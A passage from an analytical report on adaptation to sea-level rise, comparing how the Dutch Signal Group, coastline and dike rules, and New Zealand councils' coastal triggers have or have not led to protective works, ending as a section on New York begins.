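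The 15 interviewees disagreed about the Signal Group's future. Six doubted that it added much to other research in the field, six wanted small improvements, and the other three wanted a much stronger body with a firm mandate. All agreed that somebody had to do the group's work. A ministry official said a stronger group might be unwelcome because the group's signals often fitted badly into the policy process or came without funding, and because the Commissioner who passed them on had no political responsibility for them.

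The members did the work largely as volunteers. Their institutes could claim up to €10,000, and only for extra work. The chair did much of the writing. Some respondents could not find the evidence behind the group's statements. Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk proposed a small core group whose members would have at least a day a week for the task, with other experts contributing on particular subjects. They also suggested that the group could skip a year when it had nothing to report.

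Deltacommissaris (2024) replied after eighteen months and accepted most of the 22 recommendations in a lighter form. He appointed the core group for four-year terms and widened its subjects beyond physical changes, but decided that the total time spent need not grow much. By the time he replied, the group had failed to issue its 2023 advice. The institutes for social research and for public health have since joined, which addresses a complaint that the members knew a lot about water but too little about people.

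Arthur Petersen, who led the evaluation, became the group's chair in January 2024. Susan van 't Klooster, who assisted him, had helped to design the monitoring system in 2018 and is now in the core group. Their evaluation was not flattering, and it makes sense to give the job to people who know the problems. But it means that most of what is known about the group comes from people who helped to design it, belonged to it or later joined it.

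### Two reassessments

The first six-yearly reassessment ran from 2018 to 2020. The group lightly checked the list of new developments at the start, but the partners did the rest without the group. They updated the delta decisions and preferred strategies, and titled the resulting edition, roughly translated, "steadily on course towards a climate-proof Netherlands". The hardest question about the sea went to the knowledge programme, whose results were to be considered in the next reassessment.

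The second came to the opposite conclusion. Deltaprogramma (2026) summarises the final report as finding that continuing on the present course is not an option. Commissioner Co Verdaas presented the findings to the cabinet on 7 September 2026, and the Delta Programme 2027 followed on budget day, 15 September.

DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) lists the main proposals. Spending on flood defence, fresh water and climate-proofing should rise from about 1% of GDP (just over €11 billion a year) to at least 2%. The country needs new pumps at IJmuiden, and later at the Afsluitdijk, the dam that closes off the IJsselmeer, to push river water out as the sea rises. The IJsselmeer should hold more water for dry summers. Farmers in the areas most at risk from salt water may have to grow different crops. IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch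 flood safety, report warns* puts the cost of the IJmuiden pumps at between €1.4 billion and €2.3 billion, and says the proposals would also reserve land along the main rivers.

Some of this matches what the Signal Group had been watching. It had chosen winter days without drainage as an indicator in 2018, raised the issue of drainage at the Afsluitdijk in 2019 and reported falling summer flows in 2024. But the Commissioner had decided in 2024 to keep the group and the reassessment separate, with the group's advice as one input among many. The reassessment took place on a scheduled date, as it did on the Thames. In presenting the results, Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) pointed to the drought and the advance of salt water that the country had experienced that summer, which probably persuaded more people than a trend in ten rivers would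 have.

These are still proposals. Doubling the budget would take another €11 billion a year, which the government and parliament would have to approve. According to the Delta Programme, the partners also sorted upcoming decisions as part of the reassessment into those needed now, those that can wait for the next reassessment and those that can wait longer. If they used realistic lead times, this would fix the main weakness of the group's sorting rule.

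The Maeslantkering, the storm-surge barrier near Rotterdam, will test this approach. Verdaas wants preparations for its replacement to begin now. The programme's public summary, Deltaprogramma (2026), projects that the storm-surge barriers will reach the end of their lives in the second half of the century and raises the question of what the choices are. The next reassessment is due in 2032. If a new barrier needs as much lead time as the Environment Agency allows in London, 2032 would be two years too late to choose one needed by 2060.

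## Which Dutch measurements lead to works by rule?

Two older Dutch rules tie measurements to works much more closely than the Signal Group's indicators do. On the sandy coast, Rijkswaterstaat usually adds sand where its yearly survey shows that the shore has retreated past a reference line, or soon will. For dikes and other main flood defences, the law sets a maximum yearly chance of flooding, and their managers must bring them all up to standard by 2050. The coastline rule usually produces works within a few years. The dike rule has produced a large but slow programme, with 245 of nearly 1,700 km finished by the end of 2025.

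### How the coastline rule works

Since 1990 the Dutch government has tried to stop the coast from retreating permanently. *Kustlijnkaarten 2024* (2024), Rijkswaterstaat's annual report on the coastline, sets out the method. Every year since the 1960s, surveyors have measured the height of the beach and seabed along fixed lines at right angles to the shore. These 1,475 lines, called transects, are roughly 250 m apart, and most run from the first row of dunes to about 1 km out to sea.

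The waterline moves with every tide and storm, so the agency measures the sand instead. For each transect, analysts take four steps:

1. They measure the sand between the foot of the dunes and a few metres below sea level, and convert it into a single position for the coastline.
2. They fit a straight line through the positions of the last three to ten years.
3. They extend that line to the next 1 January.
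4. They compare the result with the reference line, which is roughly where the coast lay in 1990.

If the projected position is landward of the reference line, the transect counts as over the line. The reference line is the threshold, and the forecast of a crossing is the trigger. A beach that lies 20 m seaward of the line and has been retreating by 5 m a year is projected to reach it in four years. Contractors get two years to carry out a job, according to Rijkswaterstaat (2025), so planners have about two years to design the work and put it out to tender.

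Adding sand to a beach interrupts the trend in its position, and one or two surveys aren't enough to establish a new trend. Until they have three surveys, analysts start from the latest measured position and assume that the beach is eroding as fast as it did before the sand was added.

### Callantsoog and Texel

Callantsoog, a seaside village in North Holland, is an example of a forecast leading to works. Engineers strengthened the coast there in 2013, and the government later moved the reference line seaward to preserve the wider beach. A beach that sticks out erodes faster, and currents also carry sand into the nearby tidal inlet. In 2023 contractors put 800,000 cubic metres of sand on the beach, and at the start of 2026 the coastline was seaward of the reference line at every transect there.

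Rijkswaterstaat expects two transects to be over the line before 2031. Its rolling four-year plan, *Geactualiseerd suppletieprogramma 2026* (2026), therefore schedules another 390,000 cubic metres of sand on the beach for 2027–28, and 2.2 million just offshore. After the latest surveys, the agency shortened the beach job by two transects and enlarged the offshore one. It also reduced the job planned at Den Helder because the coastline was in better condition than expected, and the one at Breezand because more sand had drifted in. These changes are direct evidence that measurements influence the works, and the Thames plan could rarely offer such evidence.

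On the south-west coast of Texel, an island north of Den Helder, sand nourishment is barely keeping up with erosion. A tidal channel is moving towards the shore, and part of the beach was still landward of the reference line after contractors added 810,000 cubic metres of sand in 2024. The agency prefers to leave three years between nourishments so that life on the seabed can recover. It plans to add 2.8 million cubic metres in 2027–28, more than three times the 2024 volume, hoping to return less often.

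### How well has the coastline held?

Rijkswaterstaat has agreed with the ministry that at most 10% of transects may be over the line, which leaves room for natural movement. The share was just over 9% in *Kustlijnkaarten 2021* (2020) and 7.2% (106 transects) on 1 January 2024. Contractors had already added sand to some of those 106 transects after the survey.

The fall is hard to interpret because the government also moves the line, so a lower percentage may reflect a revision rather than a change in the coast. In 2023 the government revised the line at 11 locations. On the western end of Schiermonnikoog, another of the northern islands, most of the coast is eroding strongly, but no transect there is over the line since the revision. There can be good reasons for such changes. In Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu's *Herziening Basiskustlijn* (2012), the state secretary said he was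 moving the line landward in places to get a more realistic picture of where sand was needed. The minister formally adopts each revision, most recently in December 2024, according to Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Mededeling van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2025).

Sand volumes have been fairly steady. From 2001 the agency added an average of 12 million cubic metres a year, and since 2020 the agreed average has been 11 million. The agency cut the 2020–2023 programme by 1 million in each of two years, to a total of 38 million, excluding two sites with separate arrangements. In 2025 contractors added 9.69 million, according to Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *De Staat van Ons Water 2025*, the government's annual report on water policy. That is below the agreed average, which applies over four-year periods rather than to each year.

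The sand is spread very unevenly. The regional totals for 2014–2023 add up to about 103 million cubic metres. Ameland, with 25 km of coast, received 21.6 million of that, while Schiermonnikoog has never received any.

Rijkswaterstaat calls the policy effective and efficient. It is assessing its own work, but it publishes the result for every transect and the maps for all earlier years, so outsiders can check the claim.

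### When the agency leaves a crossing alone

A crossing does not oblige Rijkswaterstaat to add sand. Its 2026 programme lists eleven places where it expects a crossing but has no regular job planned, and gives a reason for each. Off the eastern part of Ameland, contractors added sand in 2025 and the agency is waiting for it to take effect. At the western end of Terschelling, the coast has been over the line for a long time, but nothing important is at risk. At Vlieland's harbour beach, a deep channel carries new sand straight back out to sea, so the agency is looking for a more permanent solution.

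The coastline rule is therefore weaker than a binding trigger. In practice, the agency acts unless it has a reason not to, and it publishes the reason.

The survey also affects where the sand goes more than how much is added. The government calculates the annual volume of 11 million cubic metres from how much sand the whole coastal zone, out to a depth of 20 m, needs to rise with the sea. Without the survey, contractors would probably still add a similar amount each year, but some of it would go to the wrong beaches.

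### What the dike standards require

The main flood defences are about 3,500 km long, and the law divides them into 237 segments. Since 2017 each segment has had two legal values. The *lower limit* is the highest yearly chance of flooding that the law allows. The *signalling value* is a smaller chance. Suppose the lower limit is 1 in 1,000 a year and the signalling value is 1 in 3,000. As the dike ages and the water rises, its chance of flooding passes 1 in 3,000 first, and the owner should then have time to strengthen it before the chance reaches 1 in 1,000. For some segments the two values are the same, so the owner gets no warning.

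The government set the lower limits so that nobody behind these defences has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. The limits are stricter where a flood could kill many people or do great economic damage.

Regional water boards manage most of the defences and Rijkswaterstaat manages the rest. Both must report on the condition of each defence every twelve years and describe what they will do about any that fall short (Staatscourant, 2023). *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport, 2023), the report on the first national assessment, describes the duties that follow from each value.

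| Condition at the end of 2022 | Share of segments | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Within the signalling value | 28% | Normal upkeep |
| Past the signalling value, within the lower limit | 10% | Prepares improvements, to finish before the lower limit |
| Past the lower limit | 36% | Strengthens by 2050, and limits the risk until then |
| Far past the lower limit | 26% | The same, urgently |

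The manager's duty at the signalling value is not entirely clear. The inspectorate writes in one passage that the manager *can* start preparing, and in another that it *must* take measures. One water board, WSHD, treats the value as a sign that the lower limit is approaching, and begins designing for the water levels expected in fifty or a hundred years.

Once a dike is past the lower limit, the manager must keep it as safe as possible until the permanent works are finished, for instance with extra inspections, sandbags and emergency plans. The only fixed deadline is 2050, for every segment.

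The state checks the assessment and shares the cost. If the inspectorate finds that a water board followed the rules, it issues a declaration of conformity, which the board needs before it can get money from the national flood protection programme (HWBP). The state and the water boards each pay half of that programme. The declaration does not set a starting date, and a project still has to get a place in the queue.

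### Most segments failed at once

In the first assessment, 62% of segments failed. The minister estimated in a 2023 letter to parliament that nearly 2,000 km needed work (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, 2023). The percentage somewhat exaggerates the problem, because each segment is rated by its weakest point, so one lock or a short stretch of dike can make the whole segment fail.

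Most of the segments that failed did so because the government had changed the test, not because the dikes had suddenly deteriorated. The new standards were partly stricter than the old ones and already assumed the population, economy and climate expected in 2050. Engineers had also learned more about how dikes fail, for example when water flowing underneath carries sand away. The signalling value could give no advance warning of failures caused by the new test. Only the 10% of segments between the two values were in the situation it was designed for.

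The managers could not yet calculate exact flood probabilities either, because the software was not ready. They sorted the segments into broad categories instead, and 49 of the verdicts were provisional. The law set a trigger value, but the managers could not always measure the indicator precisely enough to compare with it.

### Can the programme finish by 2050?

In a 2023 letter, the minister estimated that all the works would cost €15.7 billion to €32.9 billion, with an average of about €24 billion. The 2014 estimate was €8.5 billion to €13.8 billion, at older prices. The state and water boards were together contributing €450 million a year, or about €12.6 billion by 2050, roughly half the expected cost.

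The government has since revised the task with the water boards. According to its annual report on water policy, at the end of 2025 the position was:

| Dikes in the programme | Length |
|---|---|
| Finished and declared safe | 245 km |
| Scheduled by the water boards for the next 12 years | 868 km |
| Not yet scheduled | 580 km |

Rijkswaterstaat had another 25 km to do. An infographic in the same report appears to compare a budget of €18.1 billion with an estimated cost of €22.1 billion, which would leave a gap of €4 billion. *Deltaprogramma 2026* says in its summary that the state and water boards are adding money to keep up the pace.

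The 245 km took about ten years, or some 25 km a year. To finish the other 1,448 km by 2050, the water boards need to average 60 km a year, and they plan on 72 a year for the next twelve years. The pace will probably increase somewhat, because many projects spent those ten years in preparation. But the programme has been missing its milestones, so nearly tripling the pace is a lot to expect.

In a January letter to parliament, *Stand van zaken op verschillende onderwerpen binnen het waterveiligheidsdomein* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026), the minister acknowledged that costs were rising faster than inflation and that the incentives to work efficiently did not always work. The state and water boards had agreed on firmer central control, clearer terms at the start of each project and a better division of risks. Parliament had asked for quicker permits and tendering, and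 the minister promised to report back in autumn 2026. He still expected every dike to meet its standard by 2050.

#### Lowering the standard

The same letter announced plans to relax the standards for 11 segments. On Schiermonnikoog, the permitted chance of flooding would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year, and most of the planned dike works would no longer be needed. Rijkswaterstaat (2026) recorded in its replies to a consultation that the project is on hold. The government has already revised the island's reference coastline, which removed a reason for adding sand there.

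The minister says that the 2017 standards underestimated how easily people could get to safety, and that newer simulations show less dangerous floods in some places. Everyone would keep the same basic protection, and money would go to dikes that need it more. Most of the other changes have no immediate effect on works, so there is little sign that the government is relaxing standards just to catch up. But regional politicians wanted a separate standard for the islands and did not get one.

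### Why do these rules lead to works?

A legal duty seems to matter more for persistence than for speed, since the dikes have a very explicit one and are the slower of the two. An earlier programme covers defences that failed inspections in 2001 and 2006. It has finished 86 of its 87 projects, and the last is due in the second quarter of 2027, according to a progress report published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament. The works continued through several changes of government, but the last of these dikes will have waited at least twenty years.

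Earmarked money helps in a similar way. Both arrangements have it, so neither has to compete for new funding each time a measurement comes in. However, the dike partners agreed on their contributions in 2011, well before they knew how much work the new standards would require. The fund guaranteed that projects would start, but they had to queue once the work turned out to cost much more.

Having one owner also helps turn measurements into works. On the coast, Rijkswaterstaat carries out the survey, compares the results with the line, chooses the beaches and hires the contractors. The dike programme, by contrast, depends on agreement between the state and 21 water boards. Yet even a single owner with a legal duty does not guarantee that problems are fixed quickly. Rijkswaterstaat had finished none of its own 25 km of dike by the end of 2025. It also owns the Maeslantkering, the barrier near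 Rotterdam, which failed its legal standard for reliability in 2025 and which the agency aims to bring back up to standard by 2030.

Sand and dikes differ most clearly in how long the work takes and how easily it can be corrected. Planners can go from a forecast to a finished beach in a few years, and if they add too little sand they can add more next time, as on Texel. A mistake with a dike is much harder to correct. Strengthening one cost an average of €12.1 million a kilometre in the 2023 estimate, and the work often has to fit around houses and needs permits, so it makes sense to study a dike for longer before starting. Two programmes are too few to show how much each factor contributes, but a short lead time and a repeatable remedy fit the difference in speed better than the law or the funding does.

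The same factors help explain why the Signal Group's warnings led mostly to research. No single organisation was responsible for dealing with a faster rise in sea level after 2050, there was no budget for it, and officials had no quick remedy they could try and then adjust. Even on the coast, Rijkswaterstaat uses the yearly survey to choose which beaches receive sand, but the total amount of sand is decided more slowly and on broader grounds. The government lowered the annual average from 12 to 11 million cubic metres in 2020, after a research programme.

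## Have New Zealand councils put signals and triggers to use?

New Zealand councils have worked with signals, triggers and thresholds for more than a decade, but there is little evidence that reaching a trigger has yet led to any works on their coasts. The national guidance recommends the method but does not require it. Hawke's Bay, on the east coast of the North Island, was the first region to try to apply the guidance. After twelve years, its planners have proposed thresholds but published no trigger values, and its councils have not decided who will pay for the works.

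### What the national guidance recommends

Until 2017 the government's advice on coastal hazards was mostly an engineering manual. Ministry for the Environment (2017) replaced it with a ten-step process for councils and residents to follow together. The steps answer five questions: what is happening, what matters most, what can we do about it, how can we do it, and how do we know it is working? A council sets triggers in the seventh step, when it writes its long-term strategy. By then it should have assessed the hazards, learned what residents value and compared the options.

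Bell, Lawrence and colleagues led the writing of the 2017 guidance, *Coastal Hazards and Climate Change*. Three of them also wrote the 2018 study that proposed counting small floods. The guidance uses "signal" and "trigger" in their usual senses, but defines a threshold as a condition that people want to avoid. A New Zealand threshold therefore depends on what a community will tolerate, as well as on how much water a wall can hold back.

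Even the Ministry for the Environment has not always distinguished triggers from thresholds. *Challenges with implementing the Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy 2120* (2020), its joint case study with Hawke's Bay Regional Council, describes a trigger as "some threshold" that shows the current solution is insufficient, such as half a metre of flooding on a spring high tide. Flooding at that level is a threshold, and a council that waited for it would begin planning the next defence after the present one had failed.

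In 2020 a government-funded research programme added practice guidance that divides the work on signals and triggers into 13 tasks. The Ministry for the Environment's revised *Coastal hazards and climate change guidance* (2024) updated the advice on assessing risk and planning pathways and kept the ten steps.

Councils don't have to follow the revised guidance. Climate Adaptation Platform's *NZ Releases the 2024 Coastal Hazards and Climate Change Guidance* quotes a passage describing it as "intended to help only", and each council must choose the methods that suit its area. The New Zealand Coastal Policy Statement of 2010 is binding, and requires councils to identify the areas that coastal hazards may affect and to assess the risks over at least 100 years. Councils can do this thoroughly without setting triggers.

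### A game on the Hutt River

In 2014 only the Dutch Rhine delta and the Thames Estuary were using the method in practice, according to Lawrence and Haasnoot's *Applying and elaborating the dynamic adaptive pathways approach*. The researchers wanted to try it with a local council, which has less money and fewer specialists than a national programme. Greater Wellington Regional Council was completing its flood defences on the Hutt River, one of the largest flood schemes in the country, and the law required the council to consider the effects of climate change.

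Lawrence and Haasnoot (2016), in *What it took to catalyse uptake of dynamic adaptive pathways planning*, describe how a simulation game helped that uptake. A "knowledge broker", who carries ideas between researchers and officials, ran the game for the Hutt River. Such games have river and coastal versions. They aim to let players experience an uncertain future, practise negotiating, and think about policy decisions before they have to make them, according to slides published by EIANZ, an association of environmental practitioners.

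Lawrence, Haasnoot and colleagues (2019) report in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* that staff then used the method in their technical assessments and in a long-term plan that can accommodate changes in flood frequency. The researchers were assessing their own intervention in a single council. Its flood managers had already asked for better tools, and that request may have mattered more than the game. The Hutt work is good evidence that officials can learn to plan this way, but it doesn't show that a council will act when a trigger is reached.

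### Hawke's Bay and its nine stretches of coast

The Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy covers the most populated part of the Hawke's Bay coast, including the city of Napier. An earthquake in 1931 lifted much of the land under the city out of the sea. Nearly 8,000 homes stand less than 1.5 m above the spring high-tide mark, and erosion and flooding threaten the smaller settlements along the beaches.

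Hawke's Bay Regional Council, Napier City Council and Hastings District Council share responsibility for this coast. In late 2014 they began a joint strategy, under a committee of councillors and representatives of three Māori trusts. They divided the coast into 16 units and picked nine as priorities.

Two panels of residents, Māori representatives, businesses and officials started work in January 2017. Over eleven workshops they compared six pathways for each priority unit, ranging from doing little to moving people away, as Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy* describes. The joint committee endorsed their choices in February 2018. After a revision in 2021 the pathways were:

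| Stretch of coast | First 20 years | 20–50 years | 50–100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whirinaki | No change, or add gravel | Gravel and control structures | Sea wall |
| Bay View | No change, or add gravel | Gravel and control structures | Gravel and control structures |
| Westshore | Add gravel | Gravel and control structures | Gravel and control structures |
| Ahuriri | No change | Sea wall | Sea wall |
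| Pandora | No change | Storm-surge barrier | Storm-surge barrier |
| East Clive | No change | Gravel and groynes | Retreat |
| Haumoana | Gravel and groynes | Gravel and groynes | Retreat |
| Te Awanga | Gravel and groynes | Gravel and groynes | Gravel and groynes |
| Clifton | No change | Sea wall | Retreat |

(Groynes are barriers built out from the shore to trap sand and gravel.)

The year bands are placeholders, but without triggers they are the only part of the plan that indicates when to change course. Tom FitzGerald, a coastal consultant, objected to this in a 2021 literature review included in Traverse Environmental's *Adaptation Thresholds Development Report* (2022). The table implies that gravel alone will protect Westshore for twenty years and then stop being enough, but nobody had defined how much protection was enough.

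The first deadline at Westshore is 2027, when the councils' permit to add gravel expires. The permit allows 50,000 cubic metres a year, but the recommended pathway needs 850,000 in the first year, 17 times as much, and 100,000 a year after that. The councils therefore need a new permit regardless of how the sea changes.

#### Thresholds in numbers

In 2022 the consultants at Traverse Environmental ran three workshops with residents to decide which conditions would be unacceptable, and a separate one with council engineers and emergency staff. They kept a proposed threshold only if coastal hazards would be the cause of crossing it and somebody could collect the data. The main results were:

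| Threshold | Where | Proposed monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sea flooding cuts an essential service to most of the community for 48 hours, more than once in 5 years | All units | Regional council and local council |
| Sea flooding damages several buildings, more than once in 5 years | All units | Regional council |
| Erosion or sea flooding causes a serious injury or death | All units | Civil Defence |
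| Civil Defence declares a coastal emergency more than once in 10 years | All units | Civil Defence |
| Half of properties cannot get building insurance against coastal hazards | All units | Regional council |
| Flooding closes the beach or reserves for 7 days, more than once in 5 years | All units | Local council |
| Sea flooding cuts road access for most residents for 48 hours, more than once in 5 years | Pandora, Haumoana, Te Awanga, Clifton | Local council |
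| Erosion cuts road access for most residents | Whirinaki, Bay View, Te Awanga, Clifton | Local council |

Residents can understand these conditions without knowing statistics, and officials can check most of them against ordinary records. They are much more specific than the word "frequently" in the Dutch plan for Lake IJsselmeer.

The flood thresholds are still difficult to interpret, because they count rare events over short periods. Suppose a street floods badly once in ten years on average, which residents could tolerate. There is still a 9% chance of two or more floods in any five years. If floods become four times as frequent, averaging two in five years, there is a 41% chance that fewer than two will occur in that time and the count will miss the change. (Both figures assume that floods arrive independently.) Counting smaller floods on the same street would give a better signal.

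Two other thresholds depend on opinion. One is met when half the community thinks it has permanently lost an amenity to the sea. The other, which the consultants call "property purgatory", is met when half the community reports actual or foreseeable damage and uncertainty about recovering the losses. A long dispute over who pays for protection adds to that uncertainty, so the council could push residents towards this threshold without any change in the sea. The regional council would also have to run the surveys, although it lacked expertise in social science and economics, according to its own science strategy for 2020–2025.

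The consultants acknowledged that the proposed thresholds did not reflect the views of tangata whenua, the Māori people of the area, and that the wider community had not tested them.

#### Why the triggers are missing

The consultants had begun work on signals and triggers when they finished their report. Hawke's Bay Regional Council's online list of strategy documents includes the thresholds report but no set of triggers.

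A trigger depends on how long the council's next measure will take to put in place. The consultants put the lead time at months for adding gravel, years for a structure that needs permits, and ten years or more for retreat. Suppose erosion removes 1 m of land a year in front of a road, and one bad storm can remove another 10 m. If the next measure is gravel and takes six months, the council must act when the edge is 10.5 m from the road. The distance is 15 m for a structure that takes five years and 22 m for a retreat that takes twelve.

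So the council cannot settle a trigger until it knows which measure comes next, and that depends on what people will pay for. It could still publish a provisional distance for each option. When the distance reached 22 m, residents would know that it would soon be too late to retreat, even if nobody had chosen between retreat and a wall.

Three groups of participants in earlier workshops had independently suggested a useful signal, road access. Regular disruption would indicate that a complete loss of access was coming, and it would matter for jobs and tourism as well as safety. FitzGerald could not establish what else those workshops had produced, or whether any records survived, and recommended starting the next round from their results.

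#### Who pays?

The strategy has stalled mainly over money. Engineers estimated in 2016 that the works would cost $130–285 million (New Zealand dollars) over the century. The Ministry for the Environment and Hawke's Bay Regional Council found that the law gave overlapping duties to regional and local councils, so none of the three councils could say who was primarily responsible. The councils also disagreed about how to divide the cost between everyone who pays rates (the local property tax) and the owners who benefit most, and they worried that their choice would set a national precedent.

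The joint committee asked Raynor Asher QC, a senior lawyer, to resolve the first question. According to Hawkes Bay Today, he recommended that the regional council take charge of all coastal hazard work on this coast, including decisions about rates. The regional council agreed in principle. In February 2023, rivers flooded much of the region during Cyclone Gabrielle, and recovery spending took priority in the budget.

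Hastings and Napier cut their contributions to the strategy in 2025, according to *Hawke's Bay coastal v inland flood protection priorities at issue* (Hall, 2026). Hall also reports that in March 2026 regional councillor Neil Kirton said that coastal flooding is slow, that people chose to live by the sea, and that the region should not have to protect "a small number of high-value properties". Fellow councillor Jerf van Beek, who chairs the coastal hazards group, replied that many coastal residents are not wealthy and that councils had let them build there. He pointed out that the region had spent $11 million to protect 11 inland properties.

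Both have a point, but inland schemes got disaster funding that coastal ones lack. The cyclone quickly brought in money for river defences, on which the region is spending more than $250 million, most of it from central government. No comparable fund exists for the coast, where Hastings had spent $1.9 million on erosion in five years.

#### The position in 2026

The joint committee adopted a draft strategy in August 2024 and has not met since. The regional council has not yet included the strategy in a long-term plan, the ten-year budget that would allow it to collect rates for the works. Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *What happens next* explains that economic conditions have changed and that the council must be confident people will accept the options and the cost. The council has instead gone back to residents, surveying them in late 2025 and again, on funding, in March 2026. The second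 survey drew just over 200 responses. Focus groups in four settlements are helping to choose the preferred options again for the next long-term plan.

The first twenty-year phase nominally began in 2020, so six years of it have passed. The councils survey the beaches, add gravel at Westshore, and have built rock walls at several places, including Clifton, although the strategy's table shows no change there for the first twenty years. Hastings repaired beach crests and pumped out water after the cyclone. No published trigger started any of these works, which either responded to visible damage or continued existing programmes.

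The delay puts property owners at risk. RNZ (2024) cites a 2022 estimate that erosion could take 100 properties in the region within twenty years. Van Beek fears that insurers will leave first, and that owners will then be unable to stay or sell. The threshold of half the properties being uninsured would be reached only when insurers' withdrawal was well under way, and retreat takes at least ten years to arrange.

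### Four other coasts

Gisborne, further north, had numerical triggers before the national guidance existed. Its 2014 strategy for Wainui Beach set them as distances between the edge of the eroding bank and things at risk, such as houses and car parks. In several areas, planners seem to have chosen distances that suited the limits of public disaster insurance and left room to move a house after a storm, which is close to a proper lead-time calculation. But the strategy had no earlier signals, did not state precisely what residents would tolerate, and had no tested list of actions for each trigger. FitzGerald, who had assessed the strategy with a colleague, concluded in Traverse Environmental's review that these gaps made the triggers redundant. He also saw little effort to track how the strategy performed, so it is unclear whether erosion has reached any of the distances.

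Amberley Beach, a village in the Hurunui district north of Christchurch, has gone furthest towards retreat. The council adopted its plan in June 2023. In 2025 it built a new embankment because the sea was wearing away the old one, and a special rate covered the $750,000 cost. It also bought a farm for $3.8 million, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Council boss rejects claims climate advice was ignored*. The council proposes to create 230 sections there and offer them to the village's 109 property owners for $11,000 each.

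Kāpiti Coast District Council's *Finalised minutes CAP meeting* (2024) refer to Hurunui's use of signals, triggers and thresholds, but the newspaper's account does not connect the works to a trigger value. Hurunui's council has started on the slowest measure before it needs to, as a trigger for retreat is meant to ensure. The village's small size, the involvement of only one council and a farm being for sale probably helped more than any indicator. Nobody has to move, but some residents and neighbours object to the new subdivision.

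Waitaki District Council, on the South Island's east coast, has drafted a 50-year strategy for 12 high-risk sites. Staff recommend retreat at six of them. They would close one stretch of Beach Road as soon as councillors adopt the strategy, and another "when it becomes unsafe", according to Otago Daily Times' *Beach Rd to be permanently closed once draft coastal strategy is adopted*. The second condition has no numerical threshold. A council can close a road in a day, but opening a replacement route takes longer, so the trigger should allow time for that. At another site, the council would have to negotiate a highway diversion with the national transport agency. The council plans to monitor the bank near its wastewater plant with drones and low-tide inspections, and to review the strategy every three years.

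On the Kāpiti Coast, near Wellington, a community panel chose optional thresholds in March 2024 as a starting point for discussion with residents. The panel was still deciding which conditions to avoid, so there was nothing to monitor against yet.

### How typical are these cases?

FitzGerald's 2021 review found no case of anyone using a complete set of signals, triggers and thresholds to adapt to natural hazards. He had seen councils invest heavily in a plan and then neglect to carry it out. The reasons he gave included a lack of money, changes of staff and having no one to champion the plan.

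Four years later, Lawrence, Gallop and colleagues (2025) reviewed a decade of New Zealand practice in *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* and found a similar "implementation gap". The country knows a good deal about the likely impacts but still struggles to act in advance. Resilience Challenge's *A decade of dynamic adaptive decision making tools in Aotearoa New Zealand* reports that participants at a symposium organised by Judy Lawrence also concluded that governance and funding problems were blocking the move from plans to works. Lawrence helped bring the method to the country and write the guidance, so she had good reason to present it as a success, which makes the admission more convincing.

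Councils are also slow to produce new plans. Christchurch City Council's *Factsheet MfE Guidance* explains that triggers let it plan without fixed dates. Otago Daily Times' *Community to have say on response to rising sea levels* reports that the council has begun work on its next stretch of coast, from Taylors Mistake to the lower Heathcote River, and expects a final decision in 2028. The ministry published its guidance eleven years before that date.

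### Why is it hard to write a trigger into a planning rule?

Councils control building through regional and district plans under the Resource Management Act 1991. Suppose a district council wanted to forbid new houses on a street once the sea had cut its road twice in five years. Someone would need the authority to declare that this had happened, and buyers would need a way to find out which rule currently applied. If the plan does not settle these matters in advance, the council has to change the plan after the trigger is reached. It must then formally evaluate whether the new rule is the best way to meet the Act's purpose, and the whole process uses up lead time.

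Councils have even more difficulty with existing houses, because a lawfully built house can generally stay even if a later district rule would forbid it. Regional rules can override that protection, so the power to require retreat lies mainly with regional councils, while district councils decide most applications to build.

Hawke's Bay also has to work through a hierarchy of planning documents. Traverse Environmental's *Regulatory Workstream Background Paper* (2024) recommends putting the strategy into the regional policy statement first, because lower-level plans must follow it. The natural hazards section of the present statement names only one coastal hazard, tsunami. The regional coastal plan does map zones at risk of erosion and flooding, now and by 2100, but those zones stay fixed until the council revises them, however fast the beach retreats.

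The paper also warns that a defence can make the next step harder. At Clifton the pathway is a sea wall followed by retreat. If people see the wall as permanent and build behind it, more homes will have to move later, and their owners will have more reason to oppose retreat. A rule against further building would need to take effect when the wall is built, decades before any trigger for retreat is reached.

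Councils budget through ten-year plans, which they update every three years regardless of when triggers are reached. If a beach reaches its trigger just after an update, the next regular one is nearly three years away. A measure such as adding gravel takes only months, so waiting for the budget could take longer than the work. In 2020 the ministry and the three councils recommended linking the planning and budget laws more closely, so that councils could respond as information changed.

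In 2023 Parliament passed two acts to replace the Resource Management Act, but a new government repealed both within months and introduced its own replacement bills in December 2025. Ministers have also been preparing separate national direction on natural hazards, which was on the agenda of a Waikato Regional Council committee in June 2026 (*Strategy and Policy Committee Meeting Open Agenda*, 2026). A council that writes a conditional rule now may have to rewrite it under a different law before the rule's trigger is reached.

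Two other policy changes affect triggers more directly. Hurunui's chief executive, Hamish Dobbie, told the Otago Daily Times that the government intends to end payouts for houses damaged by floods. If it does, owners will bear more of the cost of retreat and may fight any trigger that brings retreat closer. In June 2026 the climate change minister also advised all councils against using high-end emissions scenarios. London's planners had adopted the highest official scenario as a precaution. Planners who use a lower scenario expect slower change during the lead time, and so set a later trigger. Election candidates accused Hurunui of ignoring the minister's advice, and Dobbie answered that anyone who had visited Amberley Beach in the previous ten years could see the coast changing. With a published record of the beach's width that had a trigger marked on it, he could have made the same argument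 more precisely.

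## What became of New York City's climate indicators?

In 2010 a panel of scientists advised New York City to adapt to climate change in steps, guided by monitored indicators and triggers. The panel returned to the idea in 2015 and proposed a complete monitoring system in 2019, but there is little sign that the city ever built it. The city's largest coastal works came after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the federal funding that followed. The panel has had more influence through its sea-level projections, which engineers use to decide how high to build.

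### What the panel proposed in 2010

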